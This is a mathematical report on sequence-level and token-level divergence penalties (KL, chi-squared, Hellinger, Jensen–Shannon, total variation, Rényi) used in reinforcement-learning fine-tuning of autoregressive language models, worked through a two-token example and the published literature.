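# Sequence-level and token-level divergence penalties in autoregressive language models

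## Language models, reference models and divergence penalties

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). The models now in general use are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. After training a model on large collections of text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty that grows as the model in training, called the policy, π, diverges from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

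The penalty is based on a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. A sequence-level divergence compares the two models' distributions over complete responses. A token-level divergence compares their next-token distributions at one position in a response, and a token-level penalty sums or averages these divergences across positions. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice, the sequence-level and token-level versions agree because of an identity called the chain rule. For most other divergences they don't agree, so applying a formula for whole responses token by token changes what it measures.

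### From next tokens to whole responses

Take a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The prompt together with the tokens written so far is the prefix, and each next-token distribution depends on it. The policy's probability for the whole response is a product with one factor per token and a last factor for stopping:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … · π(end | x, y)

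The last factor is the probability of a special end-of-sequence token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define a language model as a distribution over all finite strings. Under that definition, the product without its last factor is the total probability of every response that begins with y. For the response "Yes", that total also includes the probability of "Yes, but only on Sundays".

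A small example shows most of what follows. Each response has exactly two tokens, each either a or b, so there are four possible responses. Both models always stop after the second token, so the last factor in a response's probability is 1. The reference model gives each token probability 0.5 at both positions. The policy picks a first with probability 0.8. After a, it picks a again with probability 0.8; after b, it picks each token with probability 0.5.

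| Response | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Sequence ratio π/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.25 | 2.56 |
| ab | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| ba | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| bb | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The same multiplication works for a real model and a real response, and it takes little compute. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on this kind of training, Lambert does it in a few lines of code. The code runs the finished response through each model once, takes the log-probability that each model gave to every token in the response, sums them for each model, and subtracts one sum from the other. The result is the exact logarithm of the sequence ratio for that response. The divergence at a given prefix can also be computed, since a model outputs a probability for every token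 in its vocabulary and the comparison is a finite sum.

Nobody can exactly compute the average over all responses for a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of length 100, and Amini and colleagues note that the set of all finite strings is infinite. Efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but they expect none for neural networks. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) are referring to this average when they call the exact sequence-level KL divergence intractable in *A Comedy of Estimators*. To check their methods against a true value, they built a model of binary sequences, similar to the example above but larger, in which the probability of a 1 depends only on how many 1s came before. The divergence and its gradient have closed forms in this model. For larger models, practitioners sample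 responses from the policy and average over the sample.

### The penalised objective

With a reward r(x, y), the policy's training objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses to them, and D is a divergence between the two models' response distributions, averaged over prompts. The coefficient β, which some authors write as λ, is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

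Suppose aa earns a reward of 1 in the two-token example and every other sequence earns 0. The expected reward is then 0.25 under the reference model and 0.64 under the policy. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.347 nats, so the gain of 0.39 outweighs the penalty when β is below about 1.12.

Developers accept this drawback because the reward is a proxy for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reverse KL* that the reward model makes mistakes the policy can exploit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as letting the policy move enough to improve its behaviour, but not so far that training optimises the reward proxy where it is unreliable. Shah and colleagues also warn of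 language drift, in which the text stops resembling ordinary language, and catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities.

For the KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref), the best possible policy has a simple form:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference. The reference's probabilities stay in place and the reward multiplies them up or down. In the example, with the reward on aa alone, the optimal probability of aa is 0.48 at β = 1, 0.71 at β = 0.5 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. A little algebra gives, for each prompt, KL(π‖π⋆) = log Z − J(π)/β. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as minimising a KL divergence to the tilted distribution.

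The divergence penalty is older than large language models. Lambert traces it to work on dialogue agents in 2017. The first paper to train language models on human feedback in this way, in 2019, adjusted β during training. A controller raised β when the measured divergence was above a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% a step. Later practice went back to a small constant β.

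By 2026 many training recipes had dropped the penalty. Lambert lists those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them. He also reports that in his own group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. He explains the change partly by the fact that rewards from a program that checks the answer are much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Several of these recipes still restrict how far the policy may drift from the slightly older copy of itself that generated the training responses, which also requires comparing two autoregressive models.

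### f-divergences

KL is one member of a large family. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between distributions P and Q is

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)]

The formula applies f to the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome and averages the results under Q. It assumes that Q gives some probability to every outcome that P does. Language models satisfy this in the usual set-up because the function that produces their next-token probabilities never outputs an exact zero. With P = π and Q = π_ref, the ratio for a whole response is the sequence ratio, written u below. The last column gives the sequence-level value in the two-token example.

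| Divergence | f(u) | Written out over responses | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | Σ π log(π/π_ref) | 0.347 |
| Forward KL | −log u | Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π) | 0.335 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | Σ π²/π_ref − 1 | 0.821 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 2 − 2 Σ √(π · π_ref) | 0.168 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ Σ abs(π − π_ref) | 0.390 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log(2u/(u+1)) + log(2/(u+1)) | KL(π‖m) + KL(π_ref‖m), with m = (π + π_ref)/2 | 0.165 |

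The shape of f determines which departures from the reference are penalised most. Chi-squared squares the ratio, so responses that the policy has made much more likely dominate it. In the example, aa alone accounts for 0.61 of the 0.82. Forward KL grows without limit as u approaches zero, which happens when the policy assigns almost no probability to a response that the reference would give. Reverse KL stays small there and grows when the policy assigns high probability to a response that is very improbable under the reference. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon have upper bounds (1, 2 and 2 log 2 in the forms above), so past a certain point further drift adds almost nothing to the penalty.

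Wang and colleagues showed that, at the optimal policy, the reward equals β · f′(π⋆/π_ref) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. For reverse KL, f′ contains a logarithm, which is why the tilt above is exponential. For chi-squared, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), so the ratio rises only linearly with the reward; the relation then holds as long as no response's probability has fallen to zero. In the example with the reward on aa and β = 1, the best policy gives aa a probability of 0.34 under a chi-squared penalty and 0.48 under reverse KL. The same β therefore restrains the policy by a different amount under each divergence, so an experiment that swaps divergences at a fixed β also changes the strength of the restraint.

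They considered alternatives to reverse KL because it tends to concentrate a model on a few high-probability kinds of answer, which reduces diversity. They cite earlier work in which models trained under reverse KL expressed a narrow range of political views. Lambert is more doubtful about how well the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL applies to language models. The related prediction that forward KL should better preserve a model's old abilities assumes a distribution with a single peak, but language models' distributions have many.

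Names and argument order differ from paper to paper. In this report, reverse KL is KL(π‖π_ref), an average over the policy's responses, and forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π), an average over the reference model's. Wang and colleagues use the same names. *f-PO* (2024) uses "reverse" for −log u, which is forward KL in the table above, and acknowledges in a footnote that its argument order differs from other work. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) uses "reverse relative entropy" for the divergence with f(u) = −log u + u − 1. The extra u − 1 does not change the divergence, because the average of u under the reference model is exactly 1, so any multiple of u − 1 averages to zero. It does change the value at a single sampled response, and some estimators depend on that value.

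Chi-squared also depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping them in the example gives 0.738 instead of 0.821. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon are symmetric. Many authors halve Jensen–Shannon, and *f-PO* lists the halved integral beside the function f for the unhalved one.

The second distribution can also differ between papers, which is harder to notice. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) also write D_f with the policy first, and their table of functions agrees with the one above, but their second argument is a target distribution that already contains the reward, such as the tilted reference π⋆. As the identity with log Z showed, reverse KL to π⋆ is the whole penalised objective in another form. Replacing that reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon changes how the policy approaches the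 target but not the target itself, whereas replacing D in the penalised objective with Jensen–Shannon changes the optimum.

### Divergence, prefixes and gradient

The name "KL to the reference model" can refer to different penalties. What a penalty does depends on which divergence it uses, the source of the prefixes it averages over, and what the optimiser differentiates.

Choosing a divergence means choosing f and deciding whether to apply it to the sequence ratio or to each token's ratio separately. A token-by-token comparison also depends on how prefixes are weighted. In the example, the two models differ on the second token only after the prefix a, where the policy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference's are 0.5 and 0.5. That prefix has probability 0.8 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, so the same difference contributes more to a penalty averaged over the policy's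 samples than to one averaged over the reference's.

How a divergence penalty is differentiated is hard to see from its formula. A small change in the policy's parameters changes both the log ratio of a given response and how often that response, and every prefix in it, is sampled. Software can put an estimate of the divergence in the reward, where it acts as a constant weight on the gradient of the response's log-probability, or in the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. Shah and colleagues show that the same estimate produces different gradients in the two places, even when its average value is exactly right. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, similarly warns that the KL term belongs in the reward for each token, and that it is incorrect to add it afterwards to the advantage, the baseline-adjusted score that multiplies the gradient.

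## Which divergences split into a sum over tokens

Reverse KL and forward KL each equal a sum of next-token KL divergences, provided that prefixes are sampled from the model over which that KL takes its expectation. Chi-squared and squared Hellinger also have exact token-by-token formulas, but these weight prefixes differently from how often either model samples them. Jensen–Shannon splits only if the mixture weights change from prefix to prefix, and total variation has no comparable formula. The differences come from how f, the function that defines each divergence, acts on a product, since the sequence probability ratio is a product of token probability ratios.

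### The chain rule for KL

Let s_t stand for the prefix before token t. Taking the logarithm of the sequence ratio turns the product into a sum:

log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

Reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses sampled from the policy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each position has its own average. The term for position t depends only on the prefix s_t and the token y_t. Later tokens do not enter it, and their probabilities sum to 1, so they drop out. What remains is an average over y_t at a given prefix, followed by an average over prefixes. Because the policy draws y_t from π(· | s_t), the inner average is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at s_t. The outer average runs over the prefixes that the policy writes:

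KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_{s_t∼π} [KL(π(· | s_t)‖π_ref(· | s_t))]

In the two-token example, the KL divergence between the first-token distributions is 0.193 nats. After a, which the policy samples with probability 0.8, each model repeats its first-token distribution, so the divergence is again 0.193 nats. After b, the two models have the same distribution, so the divergence is zero. By the chain rule, the sequence-level KL divergence is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.193 = 0.347 nats, the same value as summing directly over the four responses.

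Splitting off one symbol at a time gives the same result. Sarkis and Zanasi (2026), in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy*, use this form for strings of bits. If the first distribution assigns probability p to an initial 1, the total divergence is the sum of the divergence for the first bit, p times the divergence between the continuations after a 1, and 1 − p times the divergence between the continuations after a 0. Repeating this step on each continuation produces a tree with a two-way choice at each node. The two-token example is a tree with three nodes, which contribute 0.193, 0.154 and 0 to the total.

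Responses of different lengths need no special treatment, since the end-of-sequence token contributes a term like any other and nothing follows it. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state the rule so that it also covers zero probabilities. Prefixes that the first distribution never produces have zero weight, and if one side of the identity is infinite, so is the other. They also give a shorter version for Markov chains, where the next symbol depends only on the previous one, so all histories with the same last symbol can share a term, but the full-prefix version is necessary for language models.

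The identity applies to the sum over positions. Dividing each response's total by its length gives a different quantity when lengths vary, even if every token term is an exact KL divergence.

Swapping the two models gives the rule for forward KL:

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_t E_{s_t∼π_ref} [KL(π_ref(· | s_t)‖π(· | s_t))]

The prefixes now come from the reference model. In the example, the token-level forward KL is 0.223 and the reference model reaches a with probability 0.5, so the sum is 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.223 = 0.335, which equals the sequence-level value. The direction of the KL determines which model must supply the prefixes, because the inner average is a KL divergence only when the samples come from the model in the numerator of the ratio.

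Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, examine the pairing in knowledge distillation, where a small student model learns to match a larger teacher. The student has the policy's role and the teacher the reference's. They point out that someone who starts from token-level losses can choose the direction and the source of the prefixes separately, which gives four objectives. All four are easy to compute in the example:

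| Token-level divergence | Prefixes from π | Prefixes from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.347 | 0.289 |
| Forward KL | 0.402 | 0.335 |

Only 0.347 and 0.335 are KL divergences between the two distributions over responses. The mixed pairings, 0.289 and 0.402, are still usable as penalties, since each is zero only when the models' next-token distributions match at every prefix that can occur. But sampling from the policy and computing token-level forward KL estimates a mixed pairing rather than sequence-level forward KL, and taking more samples does not remove the difference.

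### Other choices of f

Let π(s) be the probability that a response sampled from the policy begins with the prefix s, let π_ref(s) be the same probability under the reference model, and let u = π(s)/π_ref(s). Let v be the policy's probability for the next token given s, divided by the reference model's. Adding that token to the prefix changes the ratio from u to uv, so the f-divergence between the two models' distributions over the longer prefixes is the average of f(uv) under the reference model. A token-level divergence averages only f(v). Splitting the f-divergence into a sum over tokens therefore requires writing f(uv) in terms of f(u) and f(v).

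If both models produced every prefix equally often, u would be 1 everywhere and f(uv) would equal f(v). For any f, the divergence would then be an ordinary average of token-level divergences. This no longer holds for every f when the prefix distributions differ, and a disagreement on a single token is enough to make them differ.

For reverse KL the logarithm deals with it:

uv log(uv) = v · (u log u) + u · (v log v)

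At any given prefix, v averages to 1 under the reference model, so v · (u log u) averages to the divergence accumulated before this token. In u · (v log v), the factor v log v averages to the token-level KL at each prefix, and the factor u converts the average over the reference's prefixes into an average over the policy's. This is the chain rule again, applied one token at a time. For forward KL, the split is −log(uv) = −log u − log v, which has no factor of u, so the average is still over the reference model's prefixes.

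Powers of the ratio have a split of their own:

(uv)^α − 1 = (u^α − 1) + u^α · (v^α − 1)

Chi-squared is the case α = 2, since (u − 1)² and u² − 1 differ only by a multiple of u − 1. Averaging the identity under the reference model, and repeating it for every position, gives an exact formula:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t Σ_{s_t} [π(s_t)²/π_ref(s_t)] · χ²(s_t)

where χ²(s_t) is the token-level chi-squared at the prefix s_t. This is a sum over tokens, but with unfamiliar weights on the prefixes. In the example, the token-level value is 0.36 at the first position and again after a. Someone who copies the form of the KL chain rule gets 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.648 with the policy's prefixes and 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.540 with the reference's. The sequence-level value is 0.821. The correct weight on a is 0.8²/0.5 = 1.28, and 0.36 + 1.28 × 0.36 = 0.821.

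The weight π²/π_ref is the policy's probability for the prefix multiplied by u = π/π_ref, so prefixes that the policy has made more common count more. The weights are not probabilities, because they add up to 1 plus the chi-squared divergence accumulated so far. After the first token, this sum is 1.36. A disagreement at the next token therefore adds more to the divergence the further apart the models have already drifted.

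The naive sum can be too small or too large, so no constant correction fixes it. If the example is changed so that the policy departs from the reference after b and agrees with it after a, the exact value is 0.36 + 0.08 × 0.36 = 0.389. The naive sum is 0.432 with the policy's prefixes and 0.540 with the reference's. Both are too large, whereas they were too small in the original example.

Squared Hellinger is the case α = ½, apart from a constant factor, and its prefix weight is √(π(s) · π_ref(s)). The token-level value is 0.103. The sequence-level value is 0.168, while unweighted sums give 0.185 over the policy's prefixes and 0.154 over the reference's. (Many authors halve squared Hellinger, which changes these three values to 0.084, 0.092 and 0.077.) The exact weight on a is √0.4 = 0.632, and 0.103 + 0.632 × 0.103 = 0.168. Once the models' prefix distributions differ, the weights on prefixes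 of a given length add up to less than 1, so later disagreements count for less, as they must in a bounded divergence.

The exact formula for each of the four divergences is the first token's divergence plus a weighted sum of the later token-level divergences.

| Divergence | Weight on prefix s | Weight on a | Weight on b | Token-level value after a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | π(s) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.347 |
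| Forward KL | π_ref(s) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.335 |
| Chi-squared | π(s)²/π_ref(s) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.360 | 0.821 |
| Squared Hellinger | √(π(s) · π_ref(s)) | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.103 | 0.168 |

The general weight on a prefix s is π(s)^α · π_ref(s)^(1−α). It reduces to π(s) at α = 1 and to π_ref(s) at α = 0, which are the weights for the two KL divergences. These are the only weights in the family that match the prefix distribution of one of the models, so KL has the practical advantage that sampling from that model produces prefixes in the right proportions.

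Total variation has no such identity. Its function is ½ abs(uv − 1). If u = 2 and v = ½, the product is 1 and the response adds nothing, although both factors are far from 1. A token's disagreement can add to the total or cancel an earlier disagreement, depending on the size of u, which the token-level divergence does not capture. In the example, the token-level value is 0.30, the sums are 0.54 and 0.45, and the sequence-level value is 0.39. *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives this failure as the reason for building a distillation loss on KL instead.

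### The Jensen–Shannon mixture

Jensen–Shannon looks as if it should inherit the chain rule, since it consists of two KL divergences. In its halved form it is

JS = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(π_ref‖m), with m(y) = ½ π(y) + ½ π_ref(y)

The chain rule does apply to each half. KL(π‖m) becomes a sum of token-level KL divergences over the policy's prefixes, and KL(π_ref‖m) a sum over the reference's. Each token term, however, compares a model with the next-token distribution of m. To find that distribution, divide m's probability for the longer prefix by its probability for the shorter one. The result is

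m(· | s) = w(s) · π(· | s) + (1 − w(s)) · π_ref(· | s), with w(s) = π(s)/(π(s) + π_ref(s))

An equal mixture of the two models over whole responses does not weight them equally at every prefix. If a fair coin toss chooses which model writes the entire response, an observer who knows both models and has read the prefix s would assign probability w(s) to the policy being the writer. The observer's prediction of the next token should therefore give weight w(s) to the policy's distribution and 1 − w(s) to the other model's.

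In the example, w(a) is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615, so the probability of a second a is 0.685 under the correct mixture, compared with 0.65 under a plain half-and-half mixture. The token terms add up to the exact value, 0.0824, with the correct mixture and to 0.0841 with the plain one. The exact value is half of the 0.165 that the unhalved form gives.

This confusion has affected published work. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) claim in Theorem 1 of *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* that sequence-level KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon all decompose exactly into token-level terms. Their proof, which is correct, defines m as the average of the two distributions over whole sequences, factors m into its own next-token distributions, and applies the argument for KL to each half. But their code used an equal mixture of the two next-token distributions at every token,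 so their Jensen–Shannon experiments used a different loss from the one in the theorem. In a section they added after presenting the paper at a conference, they report the error, give the correct formula, and describe what they ran as an approximation that works well in practice. They add that the correct version has to store the probabilities from each step and would be less efficient.

The sum of token terms computed with the plain mixture is never smaller than the true JS divergence. Multiplying the plain mixtures along a response gives another distribution over responses, m̃. By the chain rule, the plain token terms sum to ½ KL(π‖m̃) + ½ KL(π_ref‖m̃), which equals JS + KL(m‖m̃). The excess, KL(m‖m̃), cannot be negative, and in the example it is 0.0017.

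The excess is no longer small on long responses. Suppose each position has two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference, regardless of the prefix. Each position then adds 0.0507 to the plain version, so its total passes log 2 ≈ 0.693 at the fourteenth token. The true Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2 at any length. With the correct mixture, w(s) moves towards 1 on prefixes typical of the policy and towards 0 on those typical of the reference, so the mixture approaches the model that generated the prefix and the later terms shrink towards zero. The plain version keeps adding 0.0507 per token, so on long responses it behaves more like KL than like the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence.

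Other losses that compare a model with a mixture have the same difficulty. Ko and colleagues describe a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with mixing weight β in place of ½, and propose a "skew" KL divergence from one model to a mixture of both. If the mixture is over whole responses, its next-token distribution again depends on how likely each model was to generate the prefix.

### Composition rules for independent tokens

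Chi-squared and squared Hellinger do not add up over tokens, but they are at least computable from token-level quantities. Which other f-divergences share that property is easiest to study when the tokens are independent, so that no next-token distribution depends on the prefix. Suppose the divergence for one token is d₁ and for another d₂. A divergence has a composition rule, or "tensorizes", if the divergence for the pair is always some fixed function τ(d₁, d₂) of those two numbers. Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, proved that any such rule has the form

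τ(d₁, d₂) = d₁ + d₂ + γ · d₁ · d₂

with a constant γ that depends on the divergence. They also found every f-divergence that has one. Apart from the trivial divergence that is always zero, the list consists of non-negative combinations of reverse and forward KL, for which γ = 0, and power divergences, whose function is a multiple of u^α − 1. Chi-squared has γ = 1 and squared Hellinger, in the unhalved form, has γ = −½. Earlier work had reached a similar list by assuming that the rule was a polynomial. Cruz and colleagues derive the form of the rule instead.

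The derivation of that form uses the fact that an f-divergence is an average. Suppose a visible coin toss, with the same bias p under both models, decides between two ways of producing the first token, one with divergence d and the other with divergence d′. The divergence for the first token is then p · d + (1 − p) · d′. If an independent second token has divergence d₂, averaging over the toss gives p · τ(d, d₂) + (1 − p) · τ(d′, d₂) for the pair, while applying the rule τ directly gives τ(p · d + (1 − p) · d′, d₂). These must be equal for every p, so τ is a straight line in its first argument. The order of two independent tokens does not affect the divergence, so τ is also a straight line in its second argument. If the models agree on one token, the pair's divergence equals that of the other token, so τ(d₁, 0) = d₁ and τ(0, d₂) = d₂. Only functions of the form d₁ + d₂ + γ · d₁ · d₂ meet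 all of these conditions.

To find the divergences that obey such a rule, Cruz and colleagues look at tokens with two possible values whose log ratios are r and −r. The divergence of such a token is a function g(r). For two independent such tokens, the log ratios add up to ±2r or cancel, and when r is small each happens about half the time. The rule requires ½ g(2r) to be close to 2 g(r), so doubling r multiplies the divergence by about four. Any divergence with a composition rule must therefore shrink like r² as the models approach each other. The size of that quadratic term and γ together determine g completely. Some values of these two constants make g oscillate, which no convex f can produce. The remaining solutions, extended to tokens without the symmetry, give the logarithms and powers on the list.

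Total variation fails this test because it shrinks like r. Two small examples show the same failure without taking a limit. Suppose a token has probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 under one model and 0.35 and 0.65 under the other. Its total variation is 0.30, and two independent copies also have a total variation of 0.30, because the mixed outcomes ab and ba are equally likely under both models. The familiar token, with 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5, also has a total variation of 0.30, but two independent copies have 0.39. No function of the token-level values can therefore give the total variation of the pair in both cases.

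Jensen–Shannon does shrink like r², but it is not on the list either. Its maximum, 2 log 2 in the unhalved form, occurs when no outcome is possible under both models. Adding another token cannot raise the divergence above this maximum, so the rule would require γ = −1/(2 log 2). For two independent copies of the familiar token, the rule would then give 0.195, but the actual value is 0.193. The exact split in the previous section does not contradict this, because its token terms are not token-level Jensen–Shannon divergences. They use a mixture that depends on the prefix even when both models draw their tokens independently.

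A sum of two divergences on the list may not be on the list itself, but it can still be tractable. Reverse KL plus chi-squared, for example, has no composition rule of its own, but one can keep the two token-level values separate, compose each one, and add the results.

With independent tokens, the product term in the rule looks harmless at first. For two familiar tokens, chi-squared is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36² = 0.85 instead of 0.72. Over a hundred tokens it dominates:

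| Divergence | Sum of 100 token-level values | Sequence-level value |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Chi-squared | 36 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Squared Hellinger | 10.3 | 1.99 |

Even for a 100-token response, which is short for a language model, summed token-level chi-squared is almost unrelated to sequence-level chi-squared. Summed token-level squared Hellinger is five times the largest value that sequence-level squared Hellinger can take.

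### Dependence between tokens

The theorem of Cruz and colleagues covers only independent factors, and a language model's tokens are not independent. When the next-token divergence varies with the prefix, there is no single d₂ for the rule, so we have to use an average. In the two-token example, chi-squared for the second token is 0.36 after a and 0 after b. Averaging over the policy's prefixes gives d₂ = 0.288, and the rule then gives 0.752. Averaging over the reference's prefixes gives d₂ = 0.18, and the rule then gives 0.605. Both results underestimate the true value of 0.821, even though the rule includes the product term.

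The rule becomes exact again if the average uses the weights from the recursion, scaled to sum to 1. For chi-squared, the weights on a and b are 1.28 and 0.08, which scale to 0.941 and 0.059. The average is then d₂ = 0.339, and the rule gives 0.36 + 0.339 + 0.36 × 0.339 = 0.821. The same method works for every power divergence, with each prefix s weighted in proportion to π(s)^α · π_ref(s)^(1−α). For squared Hellinger, the scaled weights in the example are ⅔ and ⅓. Except in the two KL cases, the scaled weights form a third distribution that neither model samples from.

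The sum of reverse and forward KL is symmetric, and when tokens are independent, its sequence-level value is the sum of its token-level values. In the example, however, its token-level value of 0.416 sums to 0.749 over the policy's prefixes and 0.624 over the reference's, while its sequence-level value is 0.682. The exact split sums the reverse part over the policy's prefixes and the forward part over the reference's, so estimating it requires samples from both models.

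Taking a logarithm removes the product term from the power divergences. The rule d₁ + d₂ + γ · d₁ · d₂ is another way of saying that the quantities 1 + γd multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. The result is the Rényi divergence. In the form given in *Chain rules for quantum channels* (2022), its order-α version is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y π(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1)

with KL(π‖π_ref) as the limit when α approaches 1. At order 2 this is log(1 + χ²). It adds exactly over independent tokens. For the hundred tokens in the table above, it is 100 × 0.307 = 30.7 where chi-squared is 2.3 × 10¹³, so it is also a far more manageable number.

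Despite its logarithm, the Rényi divergence does not generally split into a sum over tokens when later tokens depend on earlier ones. At order 2, the two-token example has a Rényi divergence of log 1.821 = 0.599. The token-level value is 0.307, and the averaged sums are 0.553 over the policy's prefixes and 0.461 over the reference's. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) gives a general substitute for the chain rule that replaces the average with the largest token-level value at any prefix. This gives an upper bound rather than an equality, here 0.307 + 0.307 = 0.615.

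When both models reach the prefix a with probability 0.8 and differ only in what follows it, every f-divergence is a plain average over prefixes, but Rényi divergence is not. The order-2 Rényi divergence is log(0.8 × 1.36 + 0.2) = 0.253, while the average of the token-level values is 0.8 × 0.307 = 0.246. They differ because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The literature uses one name for both quantities. *The Augustin Capacity and Center* (2018) defines the "conditional Rényi divergence" as the average over inputs and notes that other papers use the same notation for the joint divergence. The two definitions agree at order 1, where Rényi divergence is KL, but not at other orders.

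## How far token-level limits bound the sequence-level divergence

Total variation can't be split exactly into token-level terms, and the exact split for squared Hellinger weights prefixes differently from how either model samples them. The sum of token-level values is still an upper bound on sequence-level total variation, and a constant multiple of the sum is an upper bound on squared Hellinger. KL also bounds total variation, through Pinsker's inequality. These bounds differ most in how fast they grow with response length, and this growth weakens the guarantees of trust-region methods, which limit how far each training update can move the policy.

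### Total variation

The bound for total variation (TV) is

TV(π, π_ref) ≤ Σ_t E_{s_t∼π_ref} [TV(π(· | s_t), π_ref(· | s_t))]

We can prove the bound by replacing the policy's conditional distributions with the reference model's, one at a time from the first token to the last. This gives a chain of models that starts with the policy and ends with the reference. Two neighbouring models in the chain differ only in the conditional for one token, t. In both, the earlier tokens come from the reference and the later ones from the policy. The probabilities of the later tokens sum to 1 and drop out, so the total variation distance between the neighbours is the token-level total variation at position t, averaged over the reference's prefixes. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the policy and the reference is at most the sum of these distances. Making the replacements from the last token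 backwards gives the same bound with the policy's prefixes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves it by writing the same chain as an algebraic identity.

The two-token example has one intermediate model, which gives aa, ab, ba and bb the probabilities 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. Its distance is 0.30 from the policy and 0.15 from the reference, so the bound is their sum, 0.45. Using the policy's prefixes instead gives a bound of 0.54. The true distance between the policy and the reference is 0.39. The gap between 0.45 and 0.39 comes entirely from ab, whose probability falls from 0.16 under the policy to 0.10 under the intermediate model, then rises to 0.25 under the reference. The sum counts both changes in full, although they partly cancel.

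If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of two models differ by at most the total variation between their distributions over sequences. The two models in the example reach this limit when the reward is 1 for aa and 0 for every other sequence, since their expected rewards differ by 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39.

### Squared Hellinger

Squared Hellinger, here in the halved form that runs from 0 to 1, is the square of a distance, and the triangle inequality applies only to the distance itself. The same chain of models would therefore bound the unsquared distance by a sum of T steps, where T is the length of the response, and squaring that sum can cost a factor of T. A less obvious argument replaces T with a constant:

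H²(P, Q) ≤ c · Σ_t E_{s_t∼P} [H²(P(· | s_t), Q(· | s_t))], with c ≤ 7

Jayram proved a rule of this kind in 2009 while studying communication complexity, according to *Near-Optimal Regret for Semi-Bandit Learning of Monotone Stochastic Problems* (2026). *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) has a version with an extra logarithmic factor. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (Foster, Han and colleagues, 2024) removes that factor. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) gives the form above and calls the result "surprisingly non-obvious".

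The proof relies on a "cut-and-paste" property. Squared Hellinger distance depends on P and Q only through the product P(y) · Q(y) for each response y. Swapping the two models' next-token distributions at any position leaves these products, and therefore the distance, unchanged. The proof uses this to relate the distance between P and Q to the distances between P and models that differ from P at a single position. Each of these single-position distances is an average of token-level values over P's prefixes.

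The constant c must be greater than 1. In the two-token example, the sum over the reference's prefixes is 0.077 and the true value is 0.084, so c must be at least 1.09. A more extreme example requires a larger c. Suppose the reference opens with a rare token 1% of the time and the policy does so 6% of the time. After that token their continuations have almost nothing in common, and otherwise the models agree. The sum over the reference's prefixes is then about 0.021 and the true value about 0.035, so c must be at least about 1.7. The sum is too small because the reference rarely reaches the prefix where the models disagree, so its samples give that disagreement too little weight.

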